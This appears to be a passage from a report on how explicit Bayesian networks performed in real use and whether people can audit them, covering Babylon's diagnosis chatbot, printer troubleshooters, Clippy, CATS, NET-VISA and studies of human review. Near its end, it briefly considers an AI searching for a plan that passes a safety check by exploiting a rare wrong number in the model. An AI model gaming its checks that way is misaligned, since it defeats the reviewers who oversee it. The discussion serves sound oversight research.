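#### A better question for the same network

Most diagnostic programs rank diseases by how probable they are given the symptoms. In research from Babylon published in *Nature Communications* in 2020, Jonathan Richens, Ciarán Lee and Saurabh Johri argued that a diagnosis should be a disease that explains the symptoms, which isn't always the most probable one.

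Suppose an elderly smoker has chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema is common among elderly smokers, so the patient may well have it, but it probably isn't what caused these symptoms. Richens and colleagues therefore rank each disease by how many of the patient's symptoms they would expect to disappear if someone cured it:

expected disablement = sum, over the patient's symptoms, of P(symptom would disappear if the disease were cured | everything known about the patient)

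In an invented example, emphysema is 50% probable and angina, a heart condition, is 30% probable. Curing emphysema would have a 2% chance of removing each of the three symptoms, and curing angina would have a 25% chance. Emphysema therefore scores 0.06 and angina scores 0.75, so angina ranks first.

This is a counterfactual question, because it asks what would have happened to a particular patient who does have chest pain. Neither observed frequencies nor the network's arrows are enough to answer it. Richens and colleagues could compute the answer because noisy-OR also specifies how each disease produces each symptom, with an independent chance that the disease fails to produce it.

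The test of the method used 1,671 written cases, and 44 doctors each diagnosed at least 50 of them. The doctors were right 71.4% of the time on average. The ordinary ranking was right 72.5% of the time. The counterfactual ranking was right 77.3% of the time, which put it in the top quarter of the doctors. The biggest improvements were for rare diseases.

Both rankings used the same network with the same probabilities, so the whole gain came from finding a mistake in how the system used its model. The explicit causal model made this possible, and the case is the clearest example in medicine of the benefit that advocates of such models promise. But doctors again wrote the patient cases, so the result shows that the method works when the patient's story is clear and complete, not that patients using the app got better advice.

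#### Complaints and regulation

From 2017, David Watkins, a cancer consultant who posted anonymously as "Dr Murphy", published recordings of the chatbot missing signs of serious illness. In one test, he described a female smoker aged about 60 with sudden chest pain and nausea. The chatbot suggested a panic attack or depression. When he changed the patient's sex to male, it raised the possibility of a heart attack.

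Heart attacks are less common in women of that age than in men, so a correct network would give a woman a lower probability of having one. But the advice should also depend on how bad it would be to miss a heart attack. A 5% chance of one is a good reason to call an ambulance, even if panic is the more likely explanation. A chatbot that tells people what to do can't avoid this problem as Pathfinder's developers did, by leaving the decision to a doctor.

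In 2020 Babylon called Watkins a troll. It said that he had run about 2,400 tests and complained about roughly 100, and that its clinicians had found 20 genuine errors. Watkins chose his tests deliberately, so these figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary users got bad advice. They do show that one determined outsider could find mistakes that the company's own testing had missed.

The network was explicit, but he could see only the conversation, so he couldn't tell whether a mistake came from a wrong probability, a missing symptom or the rules that turned probabilities into advice. Babylon's staff could inspect the system, but they weren't the ones finding these errors. Critics can correct a model only if it is readable and they have access to it.

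British regulators provided little oversight. The rules at the time put symptom checkers in the lowest-risk class of medical device, which let companies certify their own products. In December 2020 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency wrote to Watkins that his concerns were valid and that it shared them, but the chatbot stayed in use.

#### Why the company failed

Babylon joined the New York Stock Exchange in 2021, valued at about $4.2 billion. By 2022 most of its revenue of over $1 billion came from American contracts that paid it a fixed amount per patient to cover the cost of care. It lost about $220 million that year. In August 2023 its American business went bankrupt, its British one went into administration, and eMed bought the British operations for £500,000.

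Those losses came from expensive contracts and fast expansion, and a perfect diagnostic network would probably not have prevented them, so the collapse is poor evidence against Bayesian diagnosis. But Babylon never showed in a trial with real patients that its network was safe, so there is no good basis for saying that bad management ruined a good model. The missed emergencies were product faults, whichever component caused them, and the company's exaggerated publicity made them more dangerous by encouraging people to trust the chatbot.

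### Most published networks never reach patients

Few medical networks get as far as these three. For a review published in 2021, Evangelia Kyrimi and colleagues screened 3,810 articles and kept the 123 that focused on Bayesian networks in healthcare. They found a gap between building an accurate network and building one that improves care. In a companion paper, they concluded that decades of research had not led to widespread use in clinics. Researchers typically stopped after measuring accuracy on past data, and many described their networks too vaguely for anyone else to rebuild or check them.

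More recent work suggests that this hasn't changed much. *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* still describes using Bayesian networks to guide treatment in real time as an emerging field, and cites TREAT as the pioneering example.

*Assessing Serious Spinal Pathology Using Bayesian Network Decision Support* shows that experts can inspect a Bayesian network and still not agree on how to correct it. Researchers built the network from clinicians' judgements, and it did well on several conditions, including one in which pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine can cause paralysis. They suspected that its errors came from flaws in how they had collected those judgements, because some risk factors known from the literature had ranked too low to be included or had never come up. When they asked spinal experts what was missing, the experts didn't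 agree on any addition.

One exception is a hospital system that used a Bayesian network to predict which patients were likely to fall, and sent nurses daily alerts with suggestions for preventing falls. Researchers compared falls on those wards with falls on similar wards over time, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review. Automatic alerts avoid the main problem with Leeds and TREAT, which was that a busy doctor had to stop and consult the system.

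But other kinds of AI have also struggled to change what doctors do. The same review describes a randomised study of septic shock alerts from two machine-learning models. Patients received the recommended early treatment 39.0% of the time with the alerts and 38.9% without them. It would therefore be a mistake to blame the poor uptake of Bayesian systems mainly on their being Bayesian.

### Comparisons with language models

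Language models are now the obvious alternative for diagnosis, but few studies compare them directly with Bayesian systems. The closest is a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open* by Mitchell Feldman and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital. They gave 36 unpublished cases to ChatGPT, Gemini and DXplain, the hospital's own program, which dates from the 1980s. DXplain scores diseases in a roughly Bayesian way, using an explicit table of how often each disease causes each finding, though it isn't a full Bayesian network.

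| | Correct disease listed, without lab results | Correct disease listed, with lab results |
|---|---|---|
| DXplain | 56% | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini | 39% | 58% |

DXplain's developers ran the test, and with only 36 cases, the differences could be due to chance. The language models are several generations old, so current ones would very likely do better. Even so, a table of probabilities from the 1980s, updated over the years, could compete with them.

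Language models can read a patient's notes, a practical advantage that may matter more than a few points of accuracy. The Leeds system required someone to fill in a form and type it into a computer, and TREAT's users had to enter data into a second system. A language model could enter the data into a Bayesian network, which could then calculate the probabilities from tables that doctors can check. The language model would also have to interpret each term as the network's builders meant it, which doctors outside Leeds often failed to do.

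## How industrial Bayesian systems performed in use

Finding faults in machines was one of the first commercial uses of Bayesian networks, because a machine such as a printer is easier to model than a medical patient. The manufacturer knows every part of the printer, the same faults turn up on thousands of identical machines, and the user can tell within minutes whether a repair worked. Engineers have also built explicit probabilistic models to guess what software users want, estimate the risk of plane crashes and monitor the world for nuclear tests, with very different results.

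### Finding faults in printers

In 1995 Heckerman, by then at Microsoft, published a method with Jack Breese and Koos Rommelse for deciding what to try first when a device such as a printer breaks. It compares plans by their expected cost of repair, which is the average cost of following a plan until the device works.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a printer has exactly one of two faults. There is a 70% chance that a roller has worn out, and replacing it takes 40 minutes. There is a 30% chance that a cable is loose, and reseating it takes 5 minutes. The user moves on to the other repair only if the printer still doesn't work, so the expected costs are:

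Roller first: 40 + 0.3 × 5 = 41.5 minutes

Cable first: 5 + 0.7 × 40 = 33 minutes

The user should try the cable first, even though the roller is more likely to be at fault. With more than two possible faults, the best order can be found without comparing every order. Suppose repair A has probability p_A of working and cost C_A, and repair B has probability p_B and cost C_B. Doing A just before B instead of just after it saves p_A × C_B − p_B × C_A on average. The plan with the lowest average cost therefore tries the repairs in descending order of p / C, which is 0.06 for the cable and 0.0175 for the roller.

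The same calculation applies to tests. If the user knew which fault it was, the average repair would take 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 5 = 29.5 minutes. A test that reveals the fault is therefore worth doing if it takes less than 3.5 minutes.

The probabilities can be rough. Starting with the cable is best unless the chance that it is the problem is below about 11%. Even if the true chance is 5%, starting with the cable wastes less than three minutes on average.

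The rule gives the cheapest plan only if exactly one thing is wrong, each repair fixes one fault, the cost of a repair doesn't depend on the earlier steps, and the user can check the device after every repair. Breese and Heckerman, in *Decision Theoretic Troubleshooting* (1996), note that under assumptions like these, the time needed to find the best plan grows only in proportion to the number of components.

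Breese and Heckerman also address the changes that troubleshooting makes to a device, a problem that diagnosis usually avoids. A user who can't print over the network might switch to printing locally and find that it works. A single static Bayesian network can't combine the failure before the switch with the success after it. They therefore assume persistence, meaning that whatever an action doesn't affect stays as it was. If the printer works locally now, its hardware was probably fine before, so the fault is more likely to be in the network connection.

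Microsoft included a Bayesian troubleshooter for printing problems in Windows 95. Hewlett-Packard and Aalborg University in Denmark then developed a more ambitious system for HP's printers in the SACSO project, which Finn Jensen and colleagues described in 2001. SACSO used approximations because finding the cheapest troubleshooting plan is NP-hard once the simple assumptions fail.

HP's support specialists had to write the models, and few of them knew any statistics. The researchers gave them a tool that built the network after they entered the possible causes of a problem, the steps that might fix each one, and the cost of each step. Cost included time, money, the risk of breaking something else, and what the researchers called insult, the offense a customer might take at being asked whether the printer is plugged in.

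Each problem, such as faint printing, has its own small model, so a specialist can add a cause to one without changing the others. This makes the system fairly easy to maintain, but someone has to keep updating it because each new product or driver brings new faults. Members of the SACSO team founded a company, Dezide, to sell the tools, so the method continued beyond the project.

The method doesn't transfer easily to every machine. *Supporting Complexity in Modeling Bayesian Troubleshooting*, a 2010 report on an industrial case, found that the real system was too large for Bayesian networks to be used directly, and proposed splitting the problem into manageable parts.

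The published evidence also mostly shows that a plan is close to the cheapest one according to the model. There is much less evidence on outcomes that matter more, such as how many customers got their printers working or how many support calls the software saved. These troubleshooters probably did help, since companies kept paying for them, but that is weaker evidence than TREAT's randomised trial.

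### Lumiere and the Office Assistant

In 1993 Microsoft researchers began the Lumiere project to infer what users of programs such as Excel were trying to do and whether they needed help. Its Bayesian networks used evidence such as how experienced the user was and whether they were searching through menus, pausing, or undoing a command.

Lumiere then weighed the benefit of offering help against the harm of interrupting. If useful advice saves a user 60 seconds and an unwanted interruption wastes 10, the program should interrupt when the chance that the user needs help is above 10 / (10 + 60), or about 14%. If the user finds an unwanted interruption as bad as losing 60 seconds, the threshold rises to 50%. Lumiere's prototype let users set the threshold.

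To find out what evidence to include, the researchers ran Wizard of Oz studies, in which experts in another room played the part of the computer, watching users' screens and typing advice. According to Eric Horvitz's page on the *Lumiere Project*, the distinctions these studies revealed later went into the networks. Horvitz and colleagues reported in 1998 that bad advice was harmful because users often assumed it was relevant and started experimenting with the features it mentioned. The experts then took this as a sign that they had guessed the user's goal correctly. A program that learned from users' behaviour could make the same mistake, because its own advice would have caused the behaviour that seemed to confirm its guess.

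One part of Lumiere, which interpreted the words in a user's question, shipped in 1995 as the Office Answer Wizard. The Office Assistant followed in Office 97, with an animated paperclip that became known as Clippy. Microsoft's page on *The Lumiere Project* says only that the prototypes were the basis for "components of" the Assistant, and the 1998 paper explains what was missing:

- It kept no lasting profile of the user, so it couldn't build up a picture of what that person already knew.
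- It considered only a few recent actions, one at a time, whereas Lumiere looked for patterns in longer sequences.
- When a user typed a question, it ignored what the user had just been doing.
- Fairly simple rules decided when to pop up with a tip, without estimating whether the tip was worth the interruption.

Many users disliked the interruptions. Microsoft turned the Assistant off by default in Office XP, released in 2001, and removed it from Office 2007.

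Clippy, which people sometimes cite as a failure of Bayesian reasoning, lacked the part of Lumiere that was supposed to stop it from annoying users. The full system might have failed too, since its threshold for interrupting depended on an estimate of how much people mind interruptions, and the prototypes never had to satisfy millions of ordinary users. Clippy's problems, like those of Babylon's chatbot, may have come from the rules that turned probabilities into actions.

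### CATS and the risk of plane crashes

The expansion of Amsterdam's Schiphol airport had been controversial for decades, partly because many people live nearby. Statistical models could estimate the risk to people on the ground, but not how a change in training or maintenance would affect it. The Dutch transport ministry therefore commissioned the Causal Model for Air Transport Safety (CATS), which a team led by Ben Ale at Delft University of Technology completed in 2009.

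CATS starts from about 30 types of accident, such as a plane running off the runway after a rejected take-off. For each, a diagram shows the events that could lead to it, and a fault tree lists the combinations of failures that could cause each event. Other parts of the model describe how fatigue, experience, workload and similar factors affect pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance technicians. CATS combines all of this in a single Bayesian network with roughly 1,400 to 1,500 variables, depending on the version, and nearly 5,000 arrows.

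Many of the probabilities came from accident and incident records. These records seldom include how tired a pilot was, and they contain even less about equally tired pilots who landed safely, so the team used expert judgement for many of the human factors. Because probability tables would have been impossibly large, the team described each variable by a distribution and put a correlation on each arrow between uncertain quantities, so each extra parent required only one more number.

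Like noisy-OR, the shortcut has a drawback. The software combined the correlations using a normal copula, which has the same pattern of dependence as a multidimensional bell curve. In this pattern, two quantities that usually rise and fall together become almost independent at their extremes. Real accidents may not follow that pattern, as the loss of Fukushima's backup generators showed.

The US Federal Aviation Administration used the accident diagrams from CATS as a starting point for its Integrated Safety Assessment Model. Decisions that Dutch regulators made because of a number from the full network are harder to identify. The diagrams are easier to reuse than the network's numbers because analysts in another country can check them against their own accidents without accepting the experts' judgements about Dutch pilots.

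Nobody could quickly find out whether the network's advice was right. Suppose it recommends a measure to cut serious accidents by 10%. To detect that reduction, analysts would need about 700 accidents from before the change and almost as many from after it. If the world has ten such accidents a year, collecting them would take about 70 years on each side of the change, and aircraft would be different by then. The team could check that CATS reproduced past accident rates, but the team had used those same accidents to build the model.

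Such a model also takes a lot of work to keep up to date. New aircraft, procedures and cockpit equipment can change hundreds of its numbers, and the experts have to be consulted again to update their judgements. A printer company has a commercial reason to do this for each new product, but a government that has paid for a research project may not.

### NET-VISA and nuclear test monitoring

The organisation that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBTO) collects data from seismic, underwater and infrasound stations around the world. Software at its data centre in Vienna has to work out which signals came from the same earthquake or explosion. This is difficult because the stations report many thousands of detections a day, and up to 90% of them are noise.

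*NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) reports that the data centre's existing software missed nearly a third of the seismic events it was supposed to find, and that about half of the events it reported weren't real. A large team of analysts corrected the software's list by hand. The software groups signals using rules of thumb, then looks for the location that best fits their arrival times.

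NET-VISA instead uses an explicit model of how events produce signals. The model covers how often events happen (about 4.6 an hour), where they tend to happen, and how deep and strong they are. For a given event, it gives the probability that each station will detect each of 14 kinds of seismic wave, and predicts when and from what direction the wave should seem to arrive. It also covers false detections at each station and the echoes that follow a real signal.

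One advantage is that a missing detection counts as evidence. Suppose a nearby station would have a 90% chance of detecting a certain earthquake. If the station detected nothing, the odds that the earthquake happened fall by a factor of ten. The older software used only the signals that stations had detected.

There are far too many possible combinations of events to check them all, so NET-VISA searches for a good explanation step by step:

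1. It treats each detection as if it might be the first wave from an event, and proposes events that could have produced it.
2. It assigns detections to the events that explain them best.
3. It tries 100 random changes to each event's location, time, depth and strength, and keeps the best.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, then deletes events that the evidence doesn't support.

The result is a single list of events, the most probable explanation the search could find. The search might miss a more probable one, and the list gives no probabilities for the alternatives. This is enough for analysts who need a draft to correct, but not for a verifier that has to bound a risk.

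#### Fewer missed events

Arora and colleagues tested NET-VISA on seven days of data that they hadn't used to build the model. It missed about 60% fewer events than the older software, without reporting more false ones. In CTBTO's preliminary tests, the reduction was 40%. The longest comparison ran from July 2018 to July 2019, with both systems running in parallel on the same detections.

| | Older software | NET-VISA |
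|---|---|---|
| Events in the analysts' final bulletin that it missed | 30% | 14% |
| Events it reported that were not in the final bulletin | 56% | 53% |

NET-VISA missed 55% fewer events, but analysts still had to work through a list in which more than half the entries didn't meet the bulletin's criteria. Some of those entries were real events that didn't qualify because too few stations had detected them.

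The comparison isn't independent of the software, because the analysts start from the older system's list and then review the extra events NET-VISA suggests. Arora and colleagues also checked NET-VISA against a more complete catalogue of earthquakes in the continental United States, and found that it had detected some real events the analysts had missed. In another test, analysts looked again at three days of data they had already reviewed. NET-VISA suggested 116 more events, and the analysts accepted 42, of which six met the criteria for the final bulletin.

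*Evaluation and comparison of the results of the NET-VISA seismic event association*, which used international and Chinese earthquake bulletins as references, found that NET-VISA is generally superior to the older software but misses some events the older software detects. A system that does well on average can still miss particular kinds of events, which could matter a great deal if someone wanted to hide an explosion.

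#### Would it dismiss an explosion in a quiet place?

NET-VISA assigns a higher prior probability to events in places where earthquakes have happened before, but a country could test a bomb somewhere that never has earthquakes. During the evaluation, someone asked whether the software would classify such a test as noise.

Arora and colleagues had allowed for this by taking 99.9% of the model's location probability from past earthquakes and spreading the other 0.1% evenly over the Earth. Without that 0.1%, places far from any known earthquake could get a probability very close to zero, which would cause much the same problem as Pathfinder's mistaken zeros.

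The evaluators could also measure how much the assumption matters, because an event's score is a sum of separate parts on a logarithmic scale. For North Korea's 2013 nuclear test, the location contributed −12.7 to a total score of 821.5, so it hardly mattered next to such strong signals. Because the model was explicit, people who noticed a worrying assumption could find the term that contained it and check its effect on a real explosion. But a much weaker explosion would leave less evidence to outweigh the penalty, and one large test can't show how small an explosion the software would catch.

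#### Keeping the model up to date

The network of seismic stations and the noise around each station change over time, though the physics of seismic waves does not. NET-VISA originally handled this by recalculating many of its probabilities every week from the last 60 days of analyst-reviewed events. Analysts were already correcting the event list as part of their work, so their corrections also provided new training data for the model.

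Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues report in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* that experts worried an error during one of these weekly updates could disrupt operations. The developers therefore calculated the probabilities from about ten years of data. On roughly eight weeks of events, the new version found 78%, compared with 77% for the old one. The difference is too small to prove that the new version is more accurate, but it suggests that making the probabilities more stable did little harm to accuracy. However, ten-year averages may be slow to reflect a recent increase in noise at a station.

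Another risk of learning from the analysts is that if they accept a false event that NET-VISA suggested, the next update treats it as real. This will matter more as the analysts rely more on NET-VISA's list, so it is important to keep comparing the results with other organisations' catalogues.

#### From prototype to standard tool

CTBTO introduced NET-VISA cautiously. The project began in 2009, and the data centre started running the software alongside the older system in July 2017. From January 2018 all the analysts used it, but only to look for extra events after they had finished with the older system's list. Over the next 1,200 days, their full list contained 4.6% more events than before, although natural variation in earthquakes may account for some of the increase.

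In 2023, Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues were still testing a version of NET-VISA that could take over the whole process (*Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*). CTBTO's annual report for 2025 (CTBTO, 2026) records that the member states' working group has accepted a proposal to make NET-VISA's list the analysts' starting point. That approval came about 16 years after the project began. The wait was due more to CTBTO's care in changing a monitoring system than to any need to rebuild the model, whose basic design has stayed the same.

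### Why some of these systems lasted

| | Printer troubleshooters | Office Assistant | CATS | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model had to cover | Faults in one product | What a user wants | Accidents across air transport | Seismic and acoustic events and the stations that detect them |
| How soon errors show | Minutes | Often seconds | Decades | Usually days |
| Who acts on the output | A user or support worker who asked for help | A user who often hadn't asked | Safety analysts and officials | Analysts who review every event |
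| What happened | Became a commercial product | Microsoft removed it | Others reused parts of it | Approved as the analysts' starting point |

A narrow subject helps, but a small model can still fail if its subject is poorly understood. Excel has a limited number of commands, yet the Assistant often failed to infer what users wanted. CATS covered a heavily regulated industry with excellent records, but its hardest parts concerned people, who behave much less consistently than printers or seismic waves.

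Quick feedback matters only if it reaches someone who can change the model. Users showed within seconds that the Assistant's advice was unwelcome, but it had no lasting profile to store what their reactions revealed about them. NET-VISA's developers could compare its list with the analysts' corrections every day.

How a system fits into people's work may be just as important. Doctors had to interrupt their work to consult TREAT, and the Assistant interrupted its users. NET-VISA gives analysts a better version of a list they had to correct anyway. None of these four systems acted on its own, and when a troubleshooter or NET-VISA is wrong, someone usually loses a few minutes. An AI system that acts without a person checking each step would need a far lower error rate than any of them achieved.

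NET-VISA's success also depends on the lucky fact that earthquakes can test a model used to detect nuclear explosions. Nuclear tests are even rarer than plane crashes, and North Korea is the only country known to have carried one out since 1998. But explosions and earthquakes send waves through the same rock to the same stations, so more than a hundred natural events a day test most of the model. Ordinary line failures and repairs would similarly test much of the battery model. CATS can learn from near misses in the same way, but only if the factors that lead to a near miss are the ones that lead to a crash. For a kind of harm that an AI might cause for the first time, there may be no common, harmless events to test the model.

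## Whether people can inspect and correct such a model

Bayesian networks have a reputation for transparency, but Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, point out that people have trouble understanding them. How much this matters for oversight depends on what people need to do with the model. An engineer reviewing the battery model might want to:

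- follow how the program arrived at a risk of 6 in 10,000 for the smaller sale
- find a mistake, such as a repair figure that includes fair-weather repairs
- challenge the limit of 10 in 10,000
- notice that the model leaves out battery fires

Most user studies of Bayesian networks have looked only at whether people can follow a calculation.

### Following one inference

A program can show which evidence mattered by removing one item at a time and recomputing the answer. Suppose a patient's risk is 20% given all the evidence. If it drops to 11% without one test result, that result mattered a lot. If it rises to 21% without another, that result mattered little and slightly lowered the risk.

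*An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to a network that predicts whether an injured patient's blood will fail to clot. For one patient, the program estimated the risk at 11%, slightly above average. It listed the evidence that raised the risk, such as blood in the chest, and the evidence that lowered it, such as the absence of a broken long bone. It then identified two hidden variables through which the evidence acted, the severity of the tissue injury and how well oxygen was reaching the tissues.

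A program that removes one item of evidence at a time can miss important evidence. If a fire and a flood have both hit a substation, and either would cause a blackout, the blackout is still certain when the program removes just one of them, so the explanation would list neither. Kyrimi and colleagues accept this risk because testing every combination of evidence would take too long.

Another approach traces the path from the evidence to the conclusion. In the Asia network, which covers lung disease, an abnormal X-ray suggests either tuberculosis or cancer, so ruling out tuberculosis makes cancer much more likely. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that finds such paths, ranks them by strength and describes them in sentences.

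The researchers showed the results to 25 people in computing and engineering, most of whom knew little about Bayesian networks, and excluded four who had misunderstood or rushed. When asked which explanation best helped them understand the reasoning, participants chose this explanation 27 times out of 41, a plain before-and-after comparison nine times, and a list of supporting and opposing evidence five times.

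However, the program uses its own approximate method to calculate the strength of each path. In tests on seven networks, the probabilities implied by its explanations differed from those of a standard inference algorithm by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, and it tended to overstate the strength of the evidence. These explanations can show an auditor which considerations mattered, but they aren't accurate enough to check a risk of 6 in 10,000. The program also becomes slow with more than about 20 variables.

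The third kind of explanation shows what would change the model's prediction. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, healthcare professionals saw tables of how a heart patient's predicted risk would change if certain measurements were different. Most of those who commented found the tables helpful, but several misread three alternative scenarios as measurements taken over time, and many thought there were too many numbers.

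One clinician said it made sense that the risk would go down if a blood marker called NT-proBNP decreased. The heart releases this marker when it is under strain, so a low level is a good sign. But a drug that removed the marker from the blood without relieving the strain would do no good. A causal model has a real advantage for oversight because it can distinguish relieving the strain from only removing the marker, which a table of changed predictions can't do.

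Explanations have had little effect on what clinicians do. Kyrimi and colleagues gave 16 experienced clinicians ten trauma cases each, showing them the network's prediction alone for half the cases and the prediction with an explanation for the other half. The explanations didn't increase their trust, and seeing the network's output didn't change their planned actions. Clinicians gave higher risk estimates for patients who had the clotting disorder when they saw an explanation, but the evidence for this effect was weak. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that adding explanations to an AI tool's recommendations didn't significantly improve users' satisfaction, trust or understanding.

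More trust isn't necessarily desirable, though. Explanations should make people trust a model less when it is wrong, but Kyrimi and colleagues couldn't test that because they used only cases the network had got right. One clinician said the output was reassuring when it agreed with their own prediction.

### Reasoning with a network

There is better evidence that networks help people think through a problem. US intelligence agencies funded the development of BARD, a program that lets small groups build Bayesian networks online. Its users list the hypotheses and evidence, choose variables, draw arrows, enter probabilities, test the network on "what if" scenarios and write a report. *BARD* (2020) explains that users work under pseudonyms and must share their own attempt at each step before seeing anyone else's. This makes them less likely to copy the first answer or defer to the most senior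 person. The program also encourages them to record their reason for each choice.

The test problems included reasoning that people find hard. For example, suppose that rain and a sprinkler each have a 30% chance of having been on overnight, independently, and that either one always wets the lawn. Seeing a wet lawn raises the probability of the sprinkler to 59%. Learning that it rained should return it to 30%, because the rain fully explains the wet lawn. People often fail to make this second adjustment, but a network makes it automatically.

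*Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of BARD for individuals. *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) tested the group version in an experiment that started with 256 people.

| | Comparison group | Score without BARD | Score with BARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz and colleagues | Individuals against individuals | 32% | 48% |
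| Korb and colleagues | Individuals against teams | 17% | 41% |

These effects are large. In Korb and colleagues' experiment, the gap on each problem was 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations of the individuals' scores, even though they had been taught pen-and-paper methods that could solve the problems.

But the comparisons weren't entirely fair. The group experiment had no teams without BARD, so some of the gain probably came from teamwork. In the other experiment, BARD users had up to three and a half hours for training, compared with an hour and a half for everyone else. The scores were also low. Markers gave points for mentioning specific considerations, which people often leave out of a report even when their reasoning is sound. But on the direct questions, which Cruz and colleagues scored separately, BARD users still got only 48% of the points, compared with 20% for the others.

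The biggest limitation for oversight is that the problem descriptions supplied the correct probabilities. BARD helped people combine those probabilities, but someone auditing an AI system's model also has to decide whether its probabilities are reliable.

An earlier experiment by the BARD team came closer to testing whether people can correct a model. Participants drew their own network, then could revise it after seeing several others, supposedly by members of their group. The revised networks were substantially better. Giving reviewers a few rival models to compare may therefore work better than asking them to approve one.

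### Finding mistakes

The closest test of whether people can catch a bad safety rule is *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), in which 62 people checked rules for robots playing capture the flag. The blue team had to avoid the red robots, reach a flag and bring it home. Participants had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could follow the rules. For instance, rules that require a robot to reach the flag but don't require it to bring the flag home allow plans that lose.

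Participants answered correctly 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They did much better on good rules than on bad ones, and when the rules allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped once they found one winning plan. A verifier instead searches for any plan that breaks the limit.

People who knew formal logic did somewhat better, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This group had only 13 participants, and such experts don't usually practise checking rules by hand. Translating the formulas into English didn't significantly improve accuracy, although participants preferred it.

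That last result is a reason for caution about studies that ask people what helps them. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), participants rated visual and structured displays of a language model's reasoning as better than plain text for detecting errors. They may be right, but Siu and colleagues' participants also preferred one format, and it didn't help them. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers claiming that formal rules are easy for people to interpret, and found that none had tested this on anyone except the papers' own authors.

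These rules were small, with at most 49 symbols. But the participants were new to the task and lost only a small bonus if they were wrong. A trained reviewer responsible for a town's power supply would probably be more careful.

Other researchers have planted errors in models to see whether people notice. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients who had trouble breathing. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from deliberately biased AI models, one of which diagnosed pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over, reduced their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. When the clinicians were also shown which parts of the X-ray the AI had relied on, their accuracy still fell by about 9 points.

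Those models were neural networks. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in 2021 that showing people how a simpler model works can make them worse at noticing its mistakes. In their experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated the prices of flats with the help of a simple formula. Those who could see a short version of the formula were better at predicting its results but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because the extra information distracted them.

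Explicit models can still help. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* cites evidence that explanations can raise people's confidence without making their judgements more accurate, and that explanations help mainly when they let people verify the answer. An engineer can check the battery model's repair figure against the repair log, but clinicians who see a highlighted patch on an X-ray have nothing to check it against. So an explicit model is most useful to a reviewer who has independent records and the time to consult them.

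### When familiar names mislead

An expert who estimates the probability that a repair takes more than three hours supplies both the variable's name and its number, but when a program learns the number from data, the name may be only a column heading. Suppose the "repair time" column measures the time from a crew's arrival to its departure, while the town needs to know how long the power is off, which includes the crew's drive through the storm. The arithmetic could be correct, and the name would still give an engineer no reason to suspect that the drive is left out.

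People tend to fill such gaps with their own assumptions. According to *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, people who saw no explanations assumed an AI classifier would judge things as they did, and more so for categories they knew well. An expert on power lines may therefore be especially likely to read the intended meaning into "repair time".

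Language models add to the problem because the probabilities they produce depend partly on the variables' names, as Nafar and colleagues showed by scrambling the names. Such a probability will often look right to a reviewer because the reviewer and the model rely on the same associations.

Storing how, when and why each variable was measured would help reviewers. They could also write down their own estimate before seeing the model's, as BARD's users do before seeing each other's work. If an engineer writes "40% of storm repairs take over three hours" and the model has 15%, the engineer has a specific difference to investigate. Writing an estimate first should also make reviewers less likely to approve a number just because it looks reasonable.

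### Noticing what is missing

The battery model omits battery fires, and reading it won't remind anyone of them. Asking experts what is missing doesn't always help either, as work on the spinal network showed.

More reviewers should help if they think differently. If each has a 30% chance of thinking of fire as a hazard, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five does is 83%. But if all five trained at the same company and learned the same checklist, that chance may be close to 30%. Reviewers also need to list hazards themselves before they see the model, because people are less likely to add to a diagram that looks complete.

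Stories may also help people notice what a model omits. In *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (2021), most participants said that scenario-based explanations were the easiest to understand after the network itself, although the researchers' example suited that method. Someone who tells the story of a stormy night from beginning to end might mention the lightning that hits the battery shed. None of these studies measured how often people notice omissions, so this benefit is only a plausible guess.

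### Auditing models written by machines

Pathfinder's expert supplied about one probability every ten seconds. At that speed, reviewing a network with 30 variables and 300 probabilities would take 50 minutes, and reviewing one with a million variables and ten probabilities for each would take 14 years of full-time work. If an AI system kept revising the model, one reviewer could review only about 3,000 changed numbers a day. Checking where each number came from would take longer than ten seconds.

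Checking a random sample of a model's numbers can reveal common errors but will probably miss a rare one. If 1% of the numbers are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if a single wrong number out of ten million makes a dangerous action look safe, the same sample has only a 0.003% chance of including it. An AI searching for the best plan that passes the safety check might be much more likely than the auditor to find that number.

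ARIA's 2026 thesis proposes that people focus on the parts that nothing else checks. Ammann argues that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. ARIA is therefore funding tools to help people state their goals, find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and trace who or what made each choice. Ammann writes that if this succeeds, a small team could "reliably steer, audit, and trust the work of a much larger agent fleet".

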